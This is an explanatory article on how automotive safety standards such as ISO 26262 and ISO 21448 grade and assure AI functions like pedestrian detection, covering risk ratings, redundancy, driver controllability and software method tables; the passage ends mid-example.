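# Risk-graded assurance requirements for AI in road vehicles

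## What does it mean to assure an AI function in a car?

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The car industry grades it. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, sorts safety requirements by how dangerous a failure would be and prescribes more rigorous development as the danger rises. The grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. A further category, QM ("quality management"), is below A and requires only a company's normal quality practice. The scheme dates from 2011, and its software requirements assume that people write the code and other people can read it. Cars now also contain neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, and engineers and standards committees still disagree about how far the scheme can apply to them.

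### A pedestrian detector

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a useful example because it is simple to describe, and both failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking when none is there can kill. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an open-source version called SMIRK in a driving simulator and published the whole safety argument with the code.

In SMIRK, a radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network that marks any pedestrians in it. When the network marks one, a second network checks whether the image is too unlike the training images to be trusted, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection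 passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

The AI component is the part of a vehicle system whose behaviour comes from a trained model. In SMIRK, that means the two networks; the radar arithmetic and the brake logic are conventional code. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the definition in the EU's AI Act is broad enough to cover any sufficiently complex rule-based system. They prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, where an AI model is something that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". That definition includes the pedestrian network but excludes the time-to-collision formula.

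The programmer of the brake logic writes its rule down (under four seconds, do this), but nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so developers train a network instead. They collect images in which a box marks each pedestrian, run the network on them, measure how far its boxes are from the right ones, and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) cites the name that Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, gave to the result, "Software 2.0", and notes that a leading network may have hundreds of millions of weights.

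So the data serve much of the purpose that a specification and source code serve elsewhere, and gaps in the data matter. For SMIRK, the team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran each through 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, angles and distances, 4,928 in all. They put three adults in the development set and held back three other figures, including the only child, for the final check. The training images therefore contain no children, and the final check partly tests whether the network recognises one anyway.

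SMIRK's networks do perception, which means working out what is around the car. Networks can also do prediction, such as estimating where a cyclist will be in two seconds, and planning, which means deciding how the car should respond. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that combine several specialised networks for one such task, systems that use a single large model for the task, and "end-to-end" designs in which one network covers the whole chain. In a modular car, an engineer can test separately whether the perception stage found a pedestrian, but an end-to-end network may not have any intermediate output that shows this.

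### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the usual scale for how much of the driving a car does. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels the driver must watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on. A Level 3 driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such limits. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021)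 reports that the 2021 revision calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and keeps "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5. SAE levels are unrelated to ASILs, so a Level 2 car can contain ASIL D functions. A high SAE level also does not indicate that a car is safe.

Emergency braking does not fit the SAE scale well. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues put SMIRK at Level 1, while an earlier paper on the same system, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), put it at Level 2. SMIRK probably belongs at neither level under SAE's rules. The 2018 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions* excludes safety systems that step in only for a moment, since they do not change the driver's role.

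The driver's role matters more than the label. An attentive driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract it if it brakes hard for a traffic cone, and the car behind may then run into the back. Borg and colleagues call these two hazards the "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking". At Level 4, without a driver, there is no human to brake for a missed pedestrian either.

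### Broken, or just not good enough

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Such malfunctions include a loose camera cable, a memory fault that corrupts some of the network's weights, and a programmer's sign error in the time-to-collision formula. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, limits the standard to hazards of this kind. The withdrawn first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), stated more explicitly that the standard does not address "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing has gone wrong.

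A network can fail to recognise someone in a dark coat even when every part works exactly as built. A different standard, ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality), covers unreasonable risk from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, and from misuse that the makers could have foreseen.

The best-known case is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) reports, without mentioning any broken part, that several sensors had detected her but the perception system could not classify her consistently, so the car could not predict her path.

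Neural networks typically fail in the second way, and ISO 26262 does little to address this. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) checked which standards address five known weaknesses of these networks, including poor generalisation to new situations and poor robustness to small disturbances. It lists none of the five as addressed by ISO 26262.

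Engineers who look only for malfunctions can therefore miss a dangerous component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, examines a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. An AI perception component helps judge whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering. The paper's malfunction analysis rated unintended activation QM because a Level 2 driver remains responsible. Its ISO 21448 analysis of the same event found possible severe injuries and a situation that drivers could not always be expected to control easily. The paper then assumed, for the sake of the example, that the remaining risk was too high. The case therefore illustrates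 how a malfunction analysis can give a low rating to a hazard that an ISO 21448 analysis treats as serious, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

Some of these problems can also arise without AI. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian about to step out between parked cars. If the specification never mentions that parked cars can hide people, the car may approach too fast whether its software is learned or hand-written. For learned software, the remedy must also include training data that contains labelled hidden areas.

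### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification means checking that a design or product meets its specification. SMIRK's specification allows the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must also miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. Engineers can check these limits by running the held-back images through the network and counting the misses.

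Validation means checking that the finished system is safe and adequate in real use, and counting does not settle that. Is 7% low enough? Does the list of requirements leave something out? SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so the network could pass every test and be useless to someone lying in the road. In the ISO 21448 process, as Borg and colleagues describe it, verification deals with hazardous scenarios that the developers already know about, while validation goes looking for the ones they do not. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" for something else, the images against which they tune a model during development. The clash causes a fair amount of confusion.)

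A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The SMIRK team built theirs with AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence and argument, from data requirements to logs of erroneous behaviour. The safety case was large, even though the team had made the operational design domain as easy as it could by limiting it to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The case holds only in simulation, and the team stresses that nobody should ever put SMIRK in a real vehicle.

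### One requirement, written three ways

A safety case can be no clearer than the requirements it argues about, and ISO 26262 distinguishes three kinds of notation for writing them. Take a small requirement for the pedestrian detector. In informal notation, which has no fixed syntax, it might read:

> The detector shall promptly report any pedestrian the car is about to hit.

Anyone can understand this wording, but two engineers can disagree about what "promptly" and "about to" mean. In *The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)*, a survey of 22 approaches to the problem, Bruel, Ebersold and colleagues (2019) describe natural language in general as easy to understand but imprecise.

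Semi-formal notation has a fixed syntax, but its meaning may be incompletely defined. Engineers often use diagrams for this, such as those of the Unified Modeling Language (UML). A strict sentence template also does the job:

> WHEN object = PEDESTRIAN AND time_to_collision < 4 s
> THEN detector REPORTS object WITHIN 0.5 s

The half-second is illustrative and equals five images at SMIRK's rate of ten per second. A tool can now check that every requirement has a condition, a response and a deadline. But the template does not specify whether one report is enough or the detector must keep reporting while the danger lasts.

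Formal notation has a mathematically defined syntax and meaning:

> ∀t ∀o: [Ped(o) ∧ TTC(o, t) < 4] → ∃u: [t ≤ u ≤ t + 0.5 ∧ Rep(o, u)]

In words, for every moment t and every object o, if o is a pedestrian and the time to collision at t is under four seconds, then the detector reports o at some moment u, at most half a second after t. Because the condition applies at every t, one early report is not enough, and reports must recur at least every half-second for as long as the danger lasts.

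The formula specifies timing exactly but does not define what makes something a pedestrian. Ped(o) has no definition in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a network to recognize pedestrians. A simulator records which objects are pedestrians, but images from the road have to be labeled by someone, and the labels can be wrong.

Some useful requirements avoid the difficulty. Hekmatnejad and colleagues built a logic for statements about what a perception system outputs over time, for example that an object gets a class within one second and then keeps it until it disappears. In a six-image sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, an object's label changes from cyclist to pedestrian in the third image. A program can detect that this breaks the rule without being given the object's true class. Such a check covers only the recordings it is run on. Formal verification is far more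 ambitious because it requires a mathematical proof that the system has the property for every input in a defined set.

### Who makes the demands

ISO standards are voluntary, but suppliers have little choice in practice. According to itemis' *ISO 26262*, a software vendor's guide, carmakers require the standard by contract. The standard does provide for such arrangements. Its first edition defined a "development interface agreement", which sets out the work and evidence that customer and supplier owe each other. For a perception system, the difficulty is deciding what the agreement should require. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether a supplier's classifier should correctly classify every object within range of the lidar (a laser scanner), or only those above a certain size in the image. If the agreement doesn't specify which objects the classifier must get right, any behaviour is acceptable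 under it.

Regulators are involved through type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle type, and through product law. Nolte and colleagues note that product laws typically require development in line with the "state of the art", which may include standards, research and industry practice. This can give a voluntary document some legal weight.

### Proportionate rigour

The grading is meant to match development effort to danger. Careful development is slow and expensive, and a carmaker that treated its rear lights like its airbags would spend a lot of money on a part whose failure is less dangerous. Engineers therefore begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, listing what could go wrong and giving each hazard a level. Abbaspour and colleagues list the failure of both rear lights as a typical ASIL A risk and an airbag that fires unprompted as ASIL D. Each hazard is addressed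 by a top-level requirement called a safety goal, which takes on the hazard's level, as do the parts that must fulfil it. The level then determines which of the standard's requirements apply: how thoroughly to test, how independent the reviewers must be, and which notations to use.

Neural networks cause problems at the last step, when engineers apply the methods attached to a level. Analysts can assign the braking function a level without considering how its software works, but many of those methods assume source code that a person can understand. After a literature review and workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg and colleagues concluded in 2018 that code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not work for deep networks. Running every line of ordinary software at least once exercises its decisions, but a typical image network performs much the same arithmetic on every image,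 so a single photograph can cover nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing. Small changes in the input can also produce large changes in the output, so it is risky to generalise from the tested images. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a network (training it further for a particular task) changes its weights and voids whatever was previously proved or validated about it. If the pedestrian detector moves from ASIL B to ASIL D, engineers know that it needs more rigorous assurance, but they have much less guidance on what to do to the network to provide it.

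## How is a driving function given its risk level?

Engineers assign risk levels to the things the whole car might do wrong, and a component such as a pedestrian detector takes its level from the worst one it could cause. The rules are in Part 3 of ISO 26262, and ISO lists the current edition, from 2018, as due for revision.

### From malfunction to hazardous event

Engineers begin by describing the function and listing the ways it could go wrong. ISO 26262 lets them choose the method. When the US Federal Transit Administration analyzed nine automated systems for city buses, it used seven prompts to find possible malfunctions in each function: failing completely, doing too much, doing too little, cutting in and out, acting in the wrong direction, acting unasked and getting stuck. For a pedestrian brake, failing completely means not braking for a pedestrian, and acting unasked means ghost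 braking. The bus analysts found 235 malfunctions this way. Many had the same effect on the vehicle, so the analysts ended up with only 18 hazards, even after adding the results of a second method.

The risk from a hazard depends on the driving situation. Unwanted braking, for example, can kill on a motorway but is only a nuisance in an empty car park. Engineers therefore pair each hazard with different driving situations, and ISO 26262 calls each pair a hazardous event. They rate every pair and give the hazard the highest rating. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, used 48 situations that combined speed, road type, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians.

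The risk level depends partly on how narrowly the analyst defines each driving situation. Motorway driving is common, but motorway driving on a wet road at dusk with a motorcycle ten metres behind is very rare. An analyst who defines situations narrowly enough can make every situation look rare and every rating low. According to the Federal Transit Administration's report, the standard guards against this by requiring situations broad enough not to lower the level inappropriately.

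### Three ratings and a table

Each hazardous event gets three ratings.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
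| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Severity is the harm a crash would do to the people in it. One method in the standard uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). An event is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing a grade 5 or 6 injury, so it can be S3 even if death is unlikely.

Exposure is how often, or for how much of the time, the car is in a situation where a given failure would be dangerous. It does not include the chance of the failure itself, which the rating takes as given. NHTSA's study treats anything above a tenth of operating time as E4. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree falling into the gap between two cars in a German motorway jam. It estimates about six such events per billion hours of driving and classes them as E0, the bottom of the scale.

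Controllability is the chance that people avoid the harm by reacting in time. This includes passengers and anyone near the car, such as a driver behind who brakes in time, as well as the car's own driver. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, an unsigned online guide, rates an event C1 if more than 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, C2 if more than 90% can, and C3 otherwise.

An event with a zero in any column needs no ASIL. For the rest, engineers look up the level in a table:

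| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

A shortcut is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. For instance, S2, E4 and C2 add up to 8, and the table has B in that cell. The rule reproduces all 36 cells of the table, half of which are QM and only one of which is D.

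The table amounts to a sum, so one step on any scale changes the result by one level, until it reaches QM. Moving an event from C3 to C2 because drivers can probably control the situation therefore lowers the level as much as moving it from S3 to S2 because the victims will probably survive. A potentially fatal hazard can be rated QM if it is rare enough or easy enough to control.

### Three functions, rated

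Most carmakers do not disclose their ASILs, for what the Federal Transit Administration describes as competitive and liability reasons. The ratings below are based directly on the class definitions, and other analysts could justify different ratings.

| Event | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking on a motorway for no reason | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Missed pedestrian, driver watching the road | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
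| Wrong speed limit on a display | 3 | 4 | 0 | – | No ASIL |
| Wrong speed limit, car adjusts its own speed | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |

Unintended full braking gets S3 because a lorry may be close behind, and E4 because many cars spend well over a tenth of their time at speed with traffic behind them. It gets C3 because, as Borg and colleagues judged for SMIRK, the driver has no chance to counteract the braking. Together these ratings give ASIL D. An analyst who expects most following drivers to brake in time would choose C2 and get ASIL C. One who also thinks most rear-end crashes are survivable would choose S2 and get ASIL B. According to the Federal Transit Administration, the industry guide SAE J2980 gives B to C for excessive braking in ordinary cars, so D is relatively strict.

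Missing a pedestrian is also rated S3. Someone stepping into the car's path is less common than motorway traffic but not rare, so the exposure is E3. The driver is watching and the brake pedal still works, so most drivers would stop in time, but perhaps not 99% of them, which makes the event C2. These ratings add up to 8. Automatic braking matters most when the driver is looking away, and the event is then C3. A pedestrian stepping out at that moment is rarer, E2, so the sum is still 8.

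The pedestrian detector would thus get a higher level for seeing people who aren't there than for missing people who are, even though the SMIRK team judged a missed pedestrian more severe. This is because a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing about ghost braking. A driverless car depends on its detector for every pedestrian who crosses in front of it, on almost every trip through a town, so missing a pedestrian becomes S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D.

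The traffic sign display gets no ASIL because it does not move the car. A driver who trusts a wrong speed limit may go too fast, and that could kill someone. But the fault is about as controllable as a fault can be, because the driver can see the sign and the road and still controls the speed. The Federal Transit Administration's analysts similarly rated an object detector QM when it only warns the driver.

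A car that adjusts its speed to the sign will accelerate if the network reads 30 as 80 in a street full of people, and the driver has to notice and brake. Most drivers will, which suggests C2 and a level of C, whereas C1 would give B. The bus study rated adaptive cruise control, which may follow speed-limit signs, between A and C. The C was for excessive acceleration, because the bus could very likely hit a pedestrian or cyclist at over 30 mph. Both cars can have the same camera, network and error rate, and differ only in how they use the output.

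Strictly, these levels cover only malfunctions, and a detector that works as built but misses a person falls under ISO 21448. According to Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) in *Risk Management Core*, ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, so in practice the rating method is much the same under both standards. Werling and colleagues, who describe how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, rate each dangerous behaviour only once, whatever caused it. They argue that for most such behaviours in a Level 3 car, nobody can rule out any kind of cause in advance.

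### How a component gets its level

A safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", takes the ASIL of its hazard, or the highest one if it covers several hazards. Engineers break the goal into requirements for parts of the system. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that each requirement inherits the goal's level. When ghost braking is rated D, the requirements that the network must not mark pedestrians where there are none and that the brake logic must not fire without a detection are also rated D.

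A network that serves two goals has to meet the stricter goal's rating. The SMIRK team assigned both of its hazards to the machine-learning requirements. With the ratings above, the network would inherit B from the missed pedestrian and D from ghost braking, so its developers would have to meet D.

A good design can sometimes avoid giving the network a high risk level. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping system, a driver cannot control a violent swerve even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing one is an ASIL D requirement. A simple limiter on steering force can meet that requirement without using the camera image. The complicated perception software can then cause only a gentle drift, which the driver can correct, so it can have a much lower level.

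A limiter is harder to use for emergency braking than for lane keeping. Gentle steering is enough to keep a car in its lane, but stopping for a pedestrian may take all the braking force the car has. A limiter that made ghost braking harmless would also weaken the braking when someone really is in the road.

### Splitting a requirement between two networks

ASIL decomposition can also lower a component's level by having two independent elements each meet the same safety requirement at a reduced level. ISO 26262 lets engineers split D into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. (Counting QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to 4.) A carmaker might hope to replace one ASIL D pedestrian-detection network with two at ASIL B.

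The elements must be independent: no single cause may defeat both, and a failure in one must not spread to the other. The benefit can be large when this holds. Werling and colleagues describe a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. After allowing for the small sample, the paper estimates their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The system fails when at least two sensors miss the same person:

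> p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The formula gives an estimate of about one failure in 90,000 encounters, using data from only 1,000 encounters. Engineers who tested the whole system without examining its parts would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. But the formula multiplies the probabilities, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently.

Two networks trained on similar data probably don't fail independently. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the second network also misses half of the people the first misses, both fail once in 2,000 encounters, 500 times as often. SMIRK's training images, for example, contain no children, so a second network trained on the same images would have the same gap, even if another team designed it and it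 ran on another chip. If both networks also use the same camera, a dirty lens impairs both.

Salay and colleagues recommend that redundant pedestrian recognisers use different models and different training sets, so that disagreement between them can reveal a failure. This helps with errors that only one network makes, but it raises no alarm when both miss the same person. In their worked example, Werling and colleagues use different sensors as well as separate training data, and still call the channels only "mostly" independent. Separate training runs alone are not evidence of independence, so a carmaker that wants credit for two networks would have to measure how often they fail on the same images.

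Redundancy can also reduce one hazard while making another worse. In SMIRK, the radar and the network must both report something before the car brakes. This reduces ghost braking, because one false report isn't enough to trigger the brakes, but it increases missed pedestrians, because a miss by either prevents braking. The two-out-of-three vote is a compromise in which no single error can trigger or prevent braking.

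According to Werling and colleagues, decomposition also requires each element to satisfy the original requirement by itself, which may be harder for neural networks. No perception channel does, since each will sometimes miss a person. In their worked example of a partly blocked lane, the requirement is ASIL B, and all three sensor channels stay at B even though voting among them masks an error in any one. They regard this as a limitation of the standard. The condition makes sense for conventional software, where either half of a pair can be expected to work unless it is faulty. But it allows no reduction in ASIL for a design that gets its safety from combining several imperfect detectors.

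### Is the driver really watching?

Controllability depends on what analysts assume about the driver. NHTSA's lane-centring study shows how much. The analysts rated five hazards for a Level 2 car twice, once with a driver who stays engaged and once with a driver who does not. With the engaged driver, four of the five were ASIL B. With the disengaged driver, all four rose to D. The fifth hazard, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was D in both cases. (The analysts had assumed no limit on steering force.)

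They added the disengaged driver because of several reports of people misusing Level 2 systems. They also had evidence on reaction times. In one study, distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a lane-departure warning, while other studies suggested that drivers need around ten seconds to return their full attention to the road. At 130 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in ten.

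The regulator's later investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, supports their concern. By the time it closed in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks on driver attention, and the regulator opened a further inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Crashes like these establish that driver inattention is foreseeable, but the line between C2 and C3 depends on what share of drivers would fail to take over, which the crashes don't establish.

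Salay and colleagues think automation can lead to harm even without misuse or a malfunction. A driver who relies on good automation for months may lose skill and respond badly when they need to act. ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunctions, so Salay and colleagues recommend widening the definition to include harm from this kind of interaction.

The lower ratings have a reasonable defence. Salem and colleagues argue that, up to Level 2, the human driver has been the standard for acceptable risk. People have generally accepted systems that the driver can overrule, or that step in only where a human could not cope. Werling and colleagues add that simple limiters remove the failures that would overwhelm a driver, and that carmakers can check the rest on the road. In their example, a lane-keeping failure once every 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and a test fleet can demonstrate that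 rate. The bus study assigned lower controllability classes, and so lower levels, partly because bus drivers are trained professionals.

Even with an attentive driver, analysts can rate similar failures differently. Werling and colleagues rate a gentle drift out of the lane as C1 and write that this usually leads to QM. In the table, C1 in an everyday situation (E4) gives QM only if the injuries are light. If someone could die, it gives B, which is the level NHTSA's analysts chose for a car that steers too little and leaves its lane.

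NHTSA's analysts offer what looks like the best compromise, which is to reserve the "engaged" rating for systems whose design ensures that the driver stays engaged. A carmaker that wants level B instead of level D then has to show that its attention checks work, and cannot rely on a warning in the owner's manual. Because the lower level depends on the driver monitor, the monitor itself becomes a safety-relevant part.

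### When there is no driver

According to NHTSA's study, ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for highly automated cars. Some Level 4 and 5 designs have no steering wheel or pedals, so the analysts assumed C3 throughout. Only the right-hand column of the table then applies, and nine of its twelve cells carry an ASIL, compared with half the cells in the full table. Any potentially fatal event in an everyday situation is automatically rated D. All five lane-centring hazards were rated D from Level 3 upwards, although at Levels 4 and 5 the handover hazard applied only if a person could still take control. If every core driving function gets the same grade, the scale no longer helps engineers decide which of them needs the most care.

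Not every event has to be rated C3, since other road users can still get out of the way. Exposure can also lower the level. In the partly blocked lane scenario, a car ahead swerves around a vehicle stopped between two lanes, and the automated car behind must react. Werling and colleagues assume that this happens once every 50 hours and that a failure to react always causes a crash, which is fatal one time in ten. A system that never reacted would therefore cause one death every 500 hours. They allow this scenario one death per billion hours, so the system may fail in at most one encounter in two million. Yet the scenario is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives only level B.

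Even for a function rated ASIL B, demonstrating that failure rate directly would take about two million encounters without a miss. The table in ISO 26262 has no entry for such a number. Salem and colleagues point out that the standard also doesn't state how much risk is acceptable or how much the measures for each ASIL must reduce it. With a driver in the car, engineers could leave both implicit and compare the system with ordinary driving. For Level 3 and above, Salem and colleagues find no agreement on what level of risk is reasonable or which measures would achieve it.

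## What does each level demand of ordinary software?

Once a software requirement has an ASIL, developers turn to Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. Its core is a set of tables that list methods, such as ways to write down a design or test code, and mark how strongly ISO recommends each one at each ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 such methods in the first edition. Some prevent faults, some find faults for developers to fix, and some keep the remaining faults from causing failures.

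### How to read a method table

ISO marks methods ++ if highly recommended at a given ASIL, + if recommended, and o if it recommends neither for nor against them. Formal verification of a design has an o at ASIL A, so a team may still use it.

The team must meet the requirement that a table supports, such as verifying the software architecture, but no mark in the table makes a method compulsory by itself. The team's choice of methods depends on how the entries are numbered. If they are numbered 1, 2, 3, the team applies every method marked + or ++ at its level. It may replace one with a method outside the table if it gives a rationale, a written argument that the replacement still meets the requirement. If the entries are numbered 1a, 1b, 1c, the methods are alternatives. The team picks a suitable combination from inside or outside the table, favors methods with higher marks, and explains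 why its choice is enough. It may use a single method if it can justify doing so.

The main tables for software design and unit testing list only alternatives, so companies have a lot of freedom in choosing methods. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, the chipmaker's line-by-line account of how its process meets the standard, shows how one company uses that freedom. ISO recommends pair programming, in which two people write code together, at all four levels. NVIDIA does not require it, because its engineers are spread around the world, often work from home, and type and read at different speeds.

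A team can even leave a whole requirement unmet if it argues that this is acceptable and has the argument evaluated under the standard's management rules. Complying at ASIL D therefore requires a team to justify its choices, and two compliant teams may have done quite different work.

### From A to D

The marks below are from the 2018 edition, as reproduced in *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook from Ansys, which sells software-development tools.

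| Area | Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | Natural language | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Notation | Informal | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Notation | Semi-formal | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Notation | Formal | + | + | + | + |
| Design verification | Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Design verification | Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Design verification | Simulation | + | + | + | ++ |
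| Design verification | Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Code coverage | Statement | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Code coverage | Branch | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Code coverage | MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

ISO lists natural language separately from other informal notations, such as free-form box-and-arrow sketches. Its examples of semi-formal notation include pseudocode, UML diagrams and block diagrams built in Simulink.

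Some methods get lower marks as the danger rises because a stricter method does the same job. In a walk-through, a designer explains a design to colleagues. An inspection does this under a fixed procedure, so it replaces the walk-through at higher levels. Statement coverage drops to + at C for a similar reason, since tests that achieve branch coverage also achieve statement coverage.

The table shows only part of the increase from A to D. Ansys reproduces eight tables on architecture, unit design and unit verification, with 56 entries in total. The number of entries marked ++ is 19 at A, 28 at B, 36 at C and 44 at D, so each level adds eight or nine. A rule about variable names counts the same as a long test campaign, so these totals are a poor measure of cost.

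A few methods go from o at the lowest level to ++ at the highest. Building a prototype to check the architecture is rated o at A and B, + at C and ++ at D. Salay and colleagues show that the first edition gave the same ratings to independent parallel redundancy, in which dissimilar programs do the same job side by side.

### What counts as covered

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose the brake logic contains this line:

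> if (pedestrian AND time_to_collision < 4) then brake

It has two conditions, which allow four tests:

| Test | Pedestrian marked? | Under 4 seconds? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Brake |
| 2 | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 3 | No | Yes | Don't brake |
| 4 | No | No | Don't brake |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every instruction at least once. Test 1 is enough, because it reaches the word "brake". Branch coverage requires the tests to make every decision come out both true and false, so the team needs test 1 and any one of the others, such as test 4.

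If the programmer typed OR instead of AND, tests 1 and 4 would still give the correct results and achieve full branch coverage, even though the program would brake for every pedestrian in view, however far away.

MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) catches this. It requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the time to collision, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in whether there is a pedestrian, so tests 1, 2 and 3 together achieve MC/DC. The mistaken OR makes the car brake in test 2, which reveals the error. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC needs as few as 11 tests.

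Coverage measures only code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten the time condition, the line would contain a single condition, and tests 1 and 4 would achieve full MC/DC without revealing the mistake. ISO therefore highly recommends, at every level, deriving tests from the requirements. Coverage then shows which code those tests have missed.

### Why not formal notation at ASIL D?

ISO recommends formal notation at all four levels but does not highly recommend it at any of them, even the level for the most dangerous functions. The most exact notation it highly recommends is semi-formal, from level C upwards.

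The footnotes to the notation tables explain that natural language is useful where a topic is easier to express in words, or for recording why the designers made a decision. They also give examples of semi-formal notation. They do not give the reasons behind the tables, so one has to look for those in practice.

One difficulty is translating requirements from natural language. *From Natural Language to Semi-Formal Notation Requirements for Automotive Safety* (2015) finds formalising requirements worthwhile, but describes even the step to semi-formal requirements as a problem in itself. Fully formal requirements leave even less undefined, so translating into them is unlikely to be easier.

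Formal languages also suit some code better than other code. Ansys sells one, Scade, and has an incentive to promote it, but its handbook says Scade is a good fit for decision logic, filtering and regulation, and much less appropriate for low-level software such as hardware drivers. A ++ rating for formal notation across all ASIL D software would cover those drivers too.

Readability probably matters too. ISO requires a design to be comprehensible, and an inspection does little good if most of the inspectors cannot read the formulas.

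NVIDIA reads the single + as freedom to decide where formal notation is appropriate, and then uses quite a lot of it. Its process is built around SPARK, a programming language with a mathematically defined meaning, in which developers can attach a "contract" to a piece of code. For the brake logic, a contract might be:

> function Brake (Pedestrian : Boolean; TTC : Float) return Boolean
> with Post => Brake'Result = (Pedestrian and TTC < 4.0);

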